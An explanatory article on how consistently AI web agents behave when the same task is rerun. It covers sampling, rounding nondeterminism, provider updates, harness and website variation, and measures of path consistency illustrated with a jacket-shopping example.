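# How consistently AI web agents behave when the same task is run again

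## What does it mean for a web agent to behave the same way twice?

An AI web agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and act on web pages. A person types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it completes the task or gives up. OpenAI's Operator is a commercial example, and Browser Use is an open-source one. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start. Two runs of the same task often differ. The agent may open different pages, take longer, or fail where it succeeded before. How much these differences matter depends on what one compares, since two runs can differ in almost every word the model writes and still end with the same purchase.

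### One task, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent to put a blue waterproof jacket, size M and under $80, into the basket of an online shop. The agent starts from the shop's home page. Its language model, called the backbone model, writes a short piece of text containing an action, such as typing "blue waterproof jacket" into the search box. A program carries out the action in a browser and passes the page of results to the model, which writes the next action, perhaps a click on the third jacket. The agent then selects the colour and size and clicks the basket button. Each repetition of this cycle is a step, and the whole task might take six or seven.

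*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a cycle in which it observes the current state, reasons about the next step, selects an action, executes it, and uses the feedback in later decisions. That feedback makes it harder for an agent than for a chatbot to behave the same way twice. If the agent clicks the second jacket in one run and the third in another, it reaches different pages and has different choices from then on.

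A language model on its own only writes text, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out, so a program called the harness has to send it a request, read the reply, carry out the actions in it, send back the results and repeat. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, divides the harness's work into three procedures: one builds the text that the model receives, one executes the action and collects the result, and one determines when to stop. On this definition, an agent is a model paired with a harness, so the same model in two harnesses makes two agents, which may well behave differently. If one harness ends every run after 30 steps and another after 50, a run that needs 35 steps fails in the first and succeeds in the second.

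Harnesses also differ in how they present a page to the model, and Kang and colleagues sort web agents by this difference. Operator and the computer-use agents built on Claude and Gemini work from screenshots and respond with mouse and keyboard actions. Browser Use parses the page's HTML and the DOM, the tree of elements that a browser builds from the HTML. AutoGen's WebSurfer relies on the accessibility tree, a compact description of the page's buttons, links, headings and text boxes with their labels, which browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users.

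The form in which an agent receives a page affects which steps a run needs. If the basket button is below the visible part of the page, an agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll and take a new screenshot before it can click. An agent that reads the code or the accessibility tree may have the button among its options from the start, if the harness includes off-screen elements. The form also affects what "the same input" means. A new advertising banner changes a screenshot but could leave the buttons and links in the accessibility tree almost unchanged.

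The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. The program then usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the highest-scoring token instead.

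*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-service agent whose next token is one of four actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The chance that two independent runs choose the same action is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, or about 0.47. That chance rises to 0.76 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.32 at temperature 2. A real action usually takes several tokens to write, so these figures are not estimates for any real agent, but they show that runs can often differ even when one action is much more likely than the others.

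### Four levels at which two runs can match

Hydari and Iqbal warn against conflating the text a model generates, the action the agent takes and the eventual consequence. The path is a useful level to add between action and consequence. A run's path is only its sequence of pages or actions, while its trajectory is the full record of every observation and action in order. Two runs of the jacket task match in text if the model writes the same words, in action if the agent clicks the same thing at a given point, in path if the whole sequence is the same, and in outcome if the errand ends the same way.

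Even "ends the same way" can mean either that two runs get the same verdict (success or failure) or that they produce the same result. If two runs put different wrong jackets in the basket, both fail, but their results differ.

An agent can easily word its reasoning differently across runs and still take the same action. In one run the model may write that the third jacket fits the budget, and in another that the third result looks suitable, but it clicks the same link both times. The measure for tool-using agents in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) counts differences in phrasing as no disagreement if the agent always calls the same tool with the same arguments.

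*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows how much an agent's wording can vary while its behaviour stays the same. It tested tool-calling agents, which send structured commands to software such as a calendar or an email account instead of using a browser. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference had to come from the models. The final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases overall, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in behaviour, because agents can call the same tools in the same order but use different search terms or dates. Still, exact wording is a poor test of whether an agent did the same thing.

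The same model output can also lead to different actions. Some harnesses number the elements on a page, so the model writes something like "click element 14". If the shop has added a link since the last run, the same command now clicks a different element.

It is also not obvious when two actions count as the same. Clicks on two different jackets match only if the target is ignored. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ignoring the destination hid real differences between decisions in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where the command "go to" made up 41–60% of all steps. In AppWorld, where agents write code that calls other programs, looser matching worked slightly better, perhaps because strict matching separated calls that differed only in minor parameters. The right level of detail therefore depends on the environment, and a figure for "same action" needs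 to come with its definition.

Different paths can lead to the same result. One household task in Ma and colleagues' data was to put a saltshaker on a cabinet, and all ten runs of one model succeeded. Five began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. They differed for a few more steps, then all reached a second countertop and took identical actions from there to the end. Many of these runs would count as different in a comparison of whole sequences, although they differed only in the search for the saltshaker. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, notes that two runs of an agent that answers questions by searching documents can also reach the same answer through different sequences of tool calls.

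Two runs can also follow the same path and reach different outcomes. If one run selects size M and another selects size L on the same page, a list of the pages visited is identical for both. Ma and colleagues also tested whether agreement between runs could predict success in WebShop, a simulated shopping site where nearly every run searches, opens a product, selects options and buys. For all three models, a measure that compared only which types of action the runs contained predicted success no better than chance. The shared routine is a likely reason, because a run that buys the wrong product contains the same types of action as one that buys the right product.

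Two runs match in outcome only if they agree on each task, even if their average success rates are the same. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, points out that two runs over the same tasks can have nearly identical total success rates while disagreeing on a meaningful fraction of the individual tasks.

### Determinism, consistency and reliability

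People often use these three words interchangeably, which causes some problems. Determinism means that identical inputs always produce identical behaviour. No number of matching runs can fully prove it, because a single differing run would disprove it.

A model that samples its output can still be deterministic, because software draws its "random" numbers from a generator that produces the same stream whenever it starts from the same internal state. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a sampled text is fully reproducible if this state, the model, its input, its settings and the numerical environment are all fixed. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take its top-scoring token, but Abichandani and colleagues observe that small differences in what the tools or the environment return can still make two runs diverge. A single call to the model may therefore be deterministic even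 when the agent built on it is not.

Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs resemble one another, whether or not they succeed. It can be high at one level and low at another, so describing an agent as 90% consistent means very little without stating the level and the measure.

Reliability also depends on whether the agent succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that all repeated runs of the same task succeed. The paper studies agents that operate a whole desktop, including some web tasks, and sorts tasks into those that an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly to cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and safety. The narrower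 definition suits repeated runs better because it gives a single probability that anyone can estimate by rerunning the task.

Two hypothetical agents could each succeed in half of all runs but differ in consistency. The first solves half the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while the second has an even chance of success on every task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds in all five runs on 50% of tasks, and the second does so on about 3%.

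The first agent is also perfectly consistent in outcome on the tasks it never solves. Rabanser and colleagues give constant failure the same full score for outcome consistency as constant success, because the score is meant to separate consistency from ability. People can also at least find and plan around a failure that happens every time.

Web agents sometimes fail a task in much the same way each time they run it. Mehta ran search agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions, and called a task consistent if the ten runs contained at most two distinct sequences of actions. On 5.5–10% of tasks, depending on the model, the agent was consistent but its most common answer was wrong. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because in a check of such cases among the hardest questions, about 30% turned out to be correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected over spelling,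 such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Before any correction for the grader, these consistent failures made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models, and 25% of the errors of Llama 3.1 70B, the most variable. Running a task again and looking for disagreement would therefore miss most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistakes. Ma and colleagues also found WebShop tasks that an agent failed every time, acting in much the same way.

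### Who needs which level

Someone who wants a jacket needs the outcome to repeat and can mostly ignore the path, unless the path has side effects. An agent that reaches the right result after sending a duplicate email or creating a conflicting calendar event, two of Yagubyan's examples, has not done the same job as one that did neither. Time and money also matter, and Rabanser and colleagues treat steady costs as a separate part of consistency. They also argue that more autonomous agents should meet a higher standard. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

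Auditors need to know the path an agent took, including details such as the order of its actions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes a returned item by confirming that it has arrived, restocking it and refunding the customer. Two runs may include the same three actions in different orders. The customer might never notice, but an auditor would want to know whether the agent issued the refund before it confirmed that the item had arrived.

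An auditor can find out what an agent did by reading the stored trajectory, even if no other run matches it. To find out whether the agent would do the same thing again, the auditor has to rerun the task, and variation in the path becomes an obstacle. Variation also makes debugging harder, because a failure that appears only occasionally is hard to trace to its cause. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed path may be unwelcome in open-ended creative work, and suggest leaving path consistency out of the score there.

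Researchers who compare agents need outcomes from several runs of each task. Mehta estimated by resampling that single-run evaluations rank models in the wrong order 29.3% of the time. Researchers also need to hold the harness fixed, or at least report it, because otherwise they may mistake a difference between harnesses for a difference between models. To explain a difference in outcomes, they have to compare paths and actions and find the divergence point, the first step at which two runs of the same task differ.

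## Why do repeated runs differ?

Some differences between runs come from the backbone model and the computers that run it. Others come from the harness or the website, and these would remain even if the model always gave the same reply to the same input.

### Token sampling

At temperatures above zero, each token is picked by a random draw, which Hydari and Iqbal describe as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1. Each token gets a stretch of the line as long as its probability, and the program draws a number and takes the token whose stretch contains it. Suppose an agent is about to type a search query, and "blue" has the stretch from 0 to 0.6 and "waterproof" the stretch from 0.6 to 0.9. A draw of 0.59 starts the query with "blue", while a draw of 0.61 starts it with "waterproof". Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a different first word can also change the rest of the query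 and perhaps the search results.

A fixed seed repeats the same random draws in the same order, but the tokens match only if the probabilities do too. If the boundary between "blue" and "waterproof" moves from 0.600 to 0.599, a draw of 0.5995 gives a different word. Such small shifts occur, and they can change the output even without random draws.

### Rounding at temperature zero

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with a limited number of digits, so they round as they add, and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Language models often run in a format called BF16, which keeps fewer than three decimal digits.

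A model computes each token's score by adding up thousands of products on a graphics processor (GPU) with many cores. A provider's server usually processes requests from several users together, as a batch. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums on its own. If it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and then add up the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, which can change how the result is rounded. The user cannot see how busy the server is, so the change looks random.

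Horace He set out this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). When he multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, he got the same result each time. But when he multiplied one row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the two results for that row differed. He also asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

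All 1,000 texts were the same with batch-invariant inference, in which the other requests in the batch do not affect the order of the additions. This is good evidence for the explanation, because removing the supposed cause also removed the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for variation in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

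Rounding changes the text only if it reverses the order of the top two tokens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two answers to the same question. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The lead in the first answer corresponds to a difference of about 0.125 between the two tokens' scores, which is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, a single rounding step could have erased the lead.

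Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. A small reasoning model's answers to maths problems diverged between set-ups in over 90% of cases with the BF16 number format, but in only 2.2% with FP32, a more precise format that needs twice the memory and time.

The two studies agree about rounding but disagree about why the order of operations changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute the change to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage that also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper, but rejects its explanation because the calculations that produce a token normally avoid operations whose order depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues' experiment cannot resolve the disagreement because it compared different set-ups and did not repeat runs on the same one.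 Its results fit the batching explanation just as well.

The order can also depend on the hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that batch-invariant calculations can still give different results on different kinds of GPU, so the result may depend on which machine handles a request.

Neither experiment involved web agents, but there are reasons to expect the same problem in them. Many agents write some reasoning before each action, and every extra token is another chance for a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens in reasoning models often had very similar probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab also points out that the order of additions can depend on whether the server processes a long input all at once or reuses stored results for part of it. Such reuse is attractive for web agents because they often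 resend a growing history at every step. Many of the resulting differences will affect only the wording, however. A later section covers how far temperature zero makes agents repeatable in practice.

### Changes by the provider

A provider can update a model, or the servers behind it, without changing the name that customers use. Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers offer a seed setting but describe the repeatability it gives as "best-effort", because the infrastructure can change.

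Repeated runs can differ because the model behind a name like "GPT-4o" has changed. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which presents a toolkit for testing web agents, reports that an agent using GPT-4o solved 31.4% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. An earlier study measured 23.5% for a very similar agent using an older version of GPT-4o. The newer version may have been better at the tasks, or its training data may have included some of the public test material. The researchers knew which version they were using because they had requested it by date, but a customer who requests only "GPT-4o" might not.

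Sampling makes individual runs differ from one another, whereas a provider's update shifts all later runs together. Runs on the same afternoon will probably all use the same version, so someone who tests an agent by running a task ten times in an hour will miss the variation caused by updates almost entirely.

### The harness

Web pages load in pieces. If the harness always takes its screenshot after two seconds, the image may show the whole page in one run and half of it in another. A page can also change between the observation and the action. Many harnesses keep a reference to each element they show the model. If the page redraws itself before the click, that reference can become stale, meaning it points to an element that no longer exists. The browser then returns an error, even if an identical button is on the screen.

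Error-handling rules and step limits can also turn small differences between runs into failures. When the standard agent in BrowserGym cannot parse the model's reply, it prompts the model again, and after four unreadable replies in a row it counts the task as a failure. A task can therefore fail because of formatting, even if the model chose the right action every time. One of the three web agents in *WAREX* (2025) had a limit of 20 steps, which leaves only two spare steps in a run that normally takes 18.

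Some pages are too long for the model, so the harness has to shorten them. One of BrowserGym's default methods is to cut text from the bottom of the page. A basket button may then be kept in one run and cut in another because the amount of text above it has changed.

Repeated runs can also interfere with one another. If two agents add items to a basket at the same time, they may change each other's basket, and *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* says that WebArena can therefore run only one agent at a time. Consecutive runs can interfere too if nobody empties the basket in between, because the second run starts with the first run's items still in it.

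### The website

A live shop's stock and prices change constantly. If the cheapest suitable jacket sells out between two runs, even a deterministic agent has to choose a different one. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses simulated sites partly because product listings and review counts change frequently on real ones. Time zone, language, location, browser and advertising can also change what an agent sees.

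Some of this variation is deliberate. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) points out that search engines may shuffle their top results, recommendation systems try out different items, and many sites run A/B tests, which show different designs to different visitors. Sites also personalise pages, so the first run can affect what the site shows in the second, for instance through a list of recently viewed products. Rerunning a task many times may also get the agent blocked, because some sites limit the number of requests from one address or show a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) to visitors that behave like programs.

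In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how such disruptions affect web agents. They built ten stable websites with 149 tasks, then ran the same tasks with one kind of disturbance at a time. Pop-ups reduced the share of checkpoints that agents passed by 4.5 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. When clicks and typing failed at random with a probability of 0.35, the drop was 3.3 to 10 points. Human testers passed every checkpoint in both conditions.

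These are changes in average performance and don't measure how much repeated runs differ. But if a site shows a pop-up on some visits and not on others, some of the performance gap will appear as variation between runs. The effect on live sites is hard to estimate from these results, because few real shops ignore a third of their customers' clicks.

### How small differences grow

In the Feynman experiment, 99.2% of the texts still agreed after the first split, but the most common complete text appeared only 78 times in 1,000 because the texts could separate at many later points. Repeated runs of an agent can also separate at many points in its sequence of actions.

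Suppose an agent takes its most likely action with probability 0.95 at every step. Two runs both take that action at a given step with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The chance that both stay on the most likely path for 10 steps is 0.9025^10, or about 36%, and for 30 steps it is about 5%. These chances depend heavily on the agent's per-step probability, rising to 82% and 55% if it is 0.99 and falling to 12% and 0.2% if it is 0.90.

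The calculation leaves out pairs of runs that take the same unlikely action. Even if the agent always took the same alternative action the other 5% of the time, counting these pairs would only raise the figure for 30 steps from 4.6% to 5.0%.

More seriously, the calculation treats all steps as independent and equally uncertain, but some tasks are much more predictable than others. If the agent always takes the most likely action on half of the tasks and does so with probability 0.90 per step on the rest, the average probability per step is still 0.95. But two runs would take the same actions for 30 steps on about 50% of tasks, rather than 5%.

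Uncertainty also varies within a task. A checkout page may have only one sensible button, while a results page may list a dozen plausible jackets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same web tasks to find where they separated. When a failed run took a wrong branch, the first wrong step for most agents was usually to open the wrong item's page. Early choices can also commit an agent to a plan and make its later steps more predictable. Search agents tend to diverge early, as the next section describes.

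Separated runs also often rejoin, though the calculation assumes they never do. In the saltshaker task, ten runs began differently and ended with identical actions. Chung and colleagues rely on this to compare runs, matching two runs wherever both reach the same state of the website and ignoring clicks and scrolls that do not change that state. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 14.3 interface steps per task but only 9.3 meaningful changes of state, so two of its runs could differ in several clicks and still pass through the same states.

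Two runs that take different actions and then reach the same page might still separate again. In Bai and colleagues' harness, the model receives the full history of its actions at every step, so its input would differ between the two runs.

The 5% is the estimated chance that two runs never leave the most likely path, not the chance that they get the same result. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that what matters is which differences survive into later processing. A different search query may not affect the result if both runs then open the same jacket's page, but ordering the wrong jacket will.

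Ding and Wang use a similar formula to calculate the chance of success. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, a six-step purchase succeeds with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%. At 0.8 per step, this falls to about 26%. They assume that steps are independent and that the agent cannot retry. Agents on real websites can often search again or go back a page, so the formula may underestimate their success rate.

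### Simulated websites and fixed seeds

To separate the model's variation from the website's, researchers can keep the website the same. *WebArena* (2023) uses self-contained sites built from open-source software and filled with data from real ones. REAL, another test environment, recreates eleven websites as fixed snapshots, according to *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025). Chung and colleagues go further and build each of their ten sites around an explicit rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action. Two runs that take the same actions on such a site get the same result, so any difference in their paths must start with the model, its servers or the harness.

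Two kinds of seed can help narrow down why runs differ. A task seed fixes the details of the test, such as which jackets are in the shop. A sampling seed fixes the model's random draws. Researchers can measure variation from sampling by keeping the task seed the same and changing the sampling seed. If runs still differ when both seeds are the same, the likely causes are rounding, changes by the provider or the timing of the harness.

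Researchers can also repeat the agent's earlier actions to check whether the website has changed. BrowserGym includes a program that does this and displays any differences between the old and new inputs to the model. The model makes no decisions in the repeated run, so the differences show what has changed outside it. The first few steps are the most informative, because the old actions may no longer make sense after something changes.

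Even a simulated site can differ between runs. Chung and colleagues classify WebArena as deterministic, while Ding and Wang list it among partially stochastic tests. Both descriptions are reasonable, because WebArena's content does not change by itself but agents can change its databases. Each run therefore starts from the same state only if someone resets the site. Agents reach the hosted REAL sites over the internet, so loading times can still vary.

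Simulated sites leave out much of what makes live ones unpredictable, such as CAPTCHAs, personalised pages and stock that sells out. Chung and colleagues also prevented agents from using Google or moving to other websites. An agent may well be less consistent on a real shop than on a copy of it.

If the same tasks are run on a live website and a fixed copy, the extra variation on the live site is at best a rough estimate of how much the website contributes, because website changes interact with the model's random sampling. A pop-up, for example, may leave the model with two almost equally likely actions where it previously had one obvious choice, so sampling can select different actions in different runs.

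## How often do agents take the same path, and how is that measured?

Path determinism is the degree to which repeated runs of one task follow the same path. Researchers have not agreed on a formula for it. Ma and colleagues compared their own measure with six others from four earlier papers, and Abichandani and colleagues proposed another in the same month. The same five runs can score 0.30 on one measure and 0.81 on another.

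Two studies give the clearest figures, though neither tested agents in a browser. In one, search agents took 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions across ten runs of the same question, depending on the model. In the other, tool-calling agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied more in the details they entered.

### What counts as a step

Before comparing two paths, a researcher has to decide what to record. A path can be a list of page addresses, a list of actions such as "click" and "type", or a list of actions with their arguments, which are details such as which link the agent clicked or what it typed.

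Page addresses are easy to record but leave out most of what a web agent does. *Region4Web* (2026) analysed Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, each with a recorded sequence of correct actions. In 78% of the 15,394 pairs of consecutive actions, both took place on the same page. An agent might tick three filters and sort the results by price without changing the address. Addresses can also make runs look more different than they are. Some shops add a session number to every address, so no two runs will match unless the researcher removes it.

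Action names alone give little information about what an agent did while browsing. *COGENT* (2026), which compares computer-use agents with people, sorts physical commands into eight classes: click, double click, right click, drag, scroll, text entry, single key and key combination. A run that buys a jacket and a run that buys a kettle could easily produce the same sequence of classes. Comparing the arguments as well, such as the text entered, distinguishes these two runs, but it also counts searches for "blue waterproof jacket" and "waterproof jacket blue" as different actions.

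Describing paths in more detail can only lower an exact-match score or leave it the same, because two runs that match in every detail also match when some details are left out. *EDGE* (Kulathumani, Nagar and colleagues, 2025) measured exact matches at two levels of detail in customer-service agents. Each agent was a network of nodes, one for each kind of request. The researchers replayed the same simulated conversations three or four times and calculated the share of runs with an identical path. A recruitment agent visited the same nodes in the same order in 98.9% of runs and took the same actions in the same order in 91.3%. For a version of that agent with more freedom to move between nodes, the figures were 90.2% and 79.8%. A car dealer's agent scored 78.9% at both levels.

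The researcher also has to decide which differences to ignore. Scrolling, waiting and clicking a button that fails to respond may not matter to a customer, but someone looking for the cause of a slow run would want to keep them.

### Five runs of one task

Suppose an agent succeeds five times in putting a suitable jacket in the basket. Each run's path can be written as a string of letters, one for each page visited: H is the shop's home page, S the search results, P any product page, F a page of featured items with its own basket buttons, and R the basket, where the customer reviews the order. Three runs follow the path HSPR. One follows HFR, going straight from the featured items to the basket. The last follows HSPSPR, in which the agent opens one jacket's page, returns to the results and opens another.

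The simplest measure is the share of runs on the commonest path, which is 3/5, or 0.6.

Pairwise exact match is the share of pairs of runs whose paths are identical. Five runs form ten pairs, and only the three pairs among the HSPR runs match, so the score is 0.3. The score estimates the chance that two new runs would follow the same path.

Normalised edit similarity gives credit for partial matches. It starts from the edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one path into the other. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer path and subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity:

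- HSPR becomes HFR in two edits (replace S with F and delete P), so the similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.
- HSPR becomes HSPSPR in two insertions, so the similarity is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.
- HFR becomes HSPSPR in four edits, so the similarity is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33.

The average over all ten pairs is (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.67 + 0.33)/10, or about 0.68. Rabanser and colleagues use this formula for the order of actions.

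Path entropy measures how widely the runs spread over different paths. Each path adds −p log₂ p to the entropy, where p is its share of the runs. The shares in the example are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464, or about 1.37 bits. Entropy is zero when all runs follow one path. With five runs, it is at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, when every run takes a different path.

Some measures ignore the order of the steps. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) defines two of these for types of action, and the same formulas work for pages. Set overlap is the number of pages that appear in both runs divided by the number that appear in either. HSPR and HFR share two of five pages, so they score 0.4. Frequency similarity compares the proportion of each path that each page makes up. In HSPR, each page makes up a quarter of the path. In HSPSPR, the search results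 and product pages make up a third each, and the other two pages a sixth each. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these proportions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if the runs have no page in common. Frequency similarity is 1 minus this divergence, or 0.98 for this pair.

A compromise is to compare the moves each run makes from one page to the next. HSPR contains the moves HS, SP and PR, while HSPSPR contains those and PS, so the two runs share three of four distinct moves. *Selective Rollout* (2026) calculates several measures from only the first few steps of each run, including one of this kind.

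| Measure | What it compares | Score for the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise exact match | whether two whole paths are identical | 0.30 |
| Overlap of moves | which page-to-page moves occur | 0.53 |
| Commonest-path share | how many runs follow the most frequent path | 0.60 |
| Edit similarity | how many edits turn one path into another | 0.68 |
| Set overlap | which pages occur | 0.76 |
| Frequency similarity | how much of each path every page takes up | 0.81 |
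| Path entropy | how widely runs spread over different paths | 1.37 bits |

### Why the scores disagree

Exact match is lower than the share of runs that take the most common path because it counts pairs of runs instead of single runs. If four of five runs follow the same path, the share is 0.8. But the fifth run differs from each of the other four, so only six of the ten pairs match, and exact match is 0.6.

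Edit similarity is higher than exact match partly because the runs have to start and end in the same places. HFR and HSPSPR share only the home page and the basket, yet their similarity is 0.33. So an average of 0.68 doesn't mean the agent made the same choice 68% of the time.

The detour in HSPSPR does not show up in the two measures that ignore order. Its set overlap with HSPR is 1, the maximum, even though the agent went back and opened a second jacket. This kind of repetition needs separate measures, which the next section covers.

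The definition of a step can change the result as much as the choice of formula can. Suppose one of the three HSPR runs bought a different suitable jacket. All three runs match if P stands for any product page, but only two would match if the researcher used exact page addresses. The most common path's share would then fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and exact match from 0.3 to 0.1, for the same set of runs.

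Measures with similar names can also differ. Rabanser and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon divergence, but *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon distance, which is its square root. For HSPR and HSPSPR, the divergence is about 0.02 and the distance about 0.14. The sequence measure in *COGENT* leaves out the end of the longer path. It would therefore treat a run that gave up at HSP as identical to a successful HSPR run, so the paper says to read the score together with path length and outcome.

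The similarity score also depends on what each run is compared with. Bouchard and Chauhan compare several runs with one reference run. In the jacket example, the average edit similarity is 0.79 if the reference is an HSPR run but 0.46 if it is an HFR run. *Agent Behavior Maps* compares single runs of different models.

Many web-agent measures compare the agent's path with a human's. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), for instance, calculates the share of a human's steps that the agent also completes. Two runs could get the same score by taking different paths, for example if each completed three of the human's four steps but missed a different one. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed, because many web goals have several legitimate routes, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out.

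The number of runs also affects these measures. With two runs, the share taking the most common path cannot be below 0.5, and the number of different paths cannot be above two. These two measures and entropy can only be compared between studies that ran each task the same number of times. Exact match is not biased by the number of runs, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. An agent that takes one path 60% of the time will take it in all five runs about 8% of the time, and in at most one run about 9% of the time. Even ten runs may be too few. Yagubyan split sets of ten runs in half, found a correlation of only 0.66 between the edit-similarity scores of the two halves, and recommends at least 30 runs.

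The choice of formula can determine whether models appear to differ in consistency. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, described about 9,000 runs of coding agents by 12 features, such as the number of steps and the share of steps that edited files. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a prediction of success, and compared runs across different tasks by those contributions. On this measure, the Claude and GPT-4o agents scored 0.77–0.83, about ten times as high as three Llama agents, which scored 0.07–0.09. When the researchers compared the features directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, with no gap between the two groups.

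### Where two runs separate

The divergence point is the second page for HSPR and HFR, and the fourth for HSPR and HSPSPR. Mehta and Yagubyan summarise divergence across a group of runs differently. Mehta takes the earliest step at which any of the runs differ, which would be 2 for the jacket task. Yagubyan averages over pairs, which would give 2.9 for the seven pairs that differ. The result also depends on whether the count starts from the first page or the first action. The agent's first action takes it from the home page to the second page, so a split at page 2 is a split at action 1.

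*Agent Behavior Maps* measures how early two paths split relative to their length, since a split at step 4 is late in a five-step task but early in a fifty-step one. It divides the number of matching steps before the split by the length of the shorter path and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score means an earlier split. For example, the paths HSPR and HFR score 0.67, while HSPR and HSPSPR score 0.25.

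Two runs usually first diverge early, even if every step is equally likely to separate them, because only pairs that still match can diverge for the first time at a later step. Suppose each step has a 30% chance of separating two runs that still match. Over four steps, about 76% of pairs separate, and about two-thirds of those do so in the first two steps. A finding that most divergence happens early is therefore weak evidence that early decisions are harder.

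A better test is to count how many of the pairs that still match separate at each step. In the jacket task, four of ten pairs separate at the second page, none of the remaining six at the third, and three of those six at the fourth. More pairs separate at the second page, but a pair that still matches is more likely to separate at the fourth. *Agent Behavior Maps* calculates this kind of conditional disagreement, but for pairs of models rather than repeated runs.

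Runs of the same task can diverge within a few turns. In *Rep2Skill* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted ALFWorld's simulated household tasks in groups of four runs. By the fifth turn, 82.7% of pairs of runs took different actions, and 88.4% of runs had followed a sequence that no other run in their group shared. Over the first 15 turns, the median edit distance between runs was 0.607, a similarity of about 0.39, so although few runs matched exactly, they still had a fair amount in common. Larger models would probably diverge later.

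### Comparing decisions made in the same place

After two runs diverge, comparing them step by step can be misleading. At step 4, one agent may be at the basket while the other is back at the search results. They will naturally do different things, which doesn't show whether they would have acted alike in the same place.

Ma and colleagues therefore compare actions taken from the same state. They merge all runs of a task into one graph, in which each node is a state and each arrow an action. A node's score is the share of pairs of runs that took the same action there, or zero if only one run visited it. They multiply each node's score by the number of runs that visited it, add up the results, and divide by the total number of actions in all the runs.

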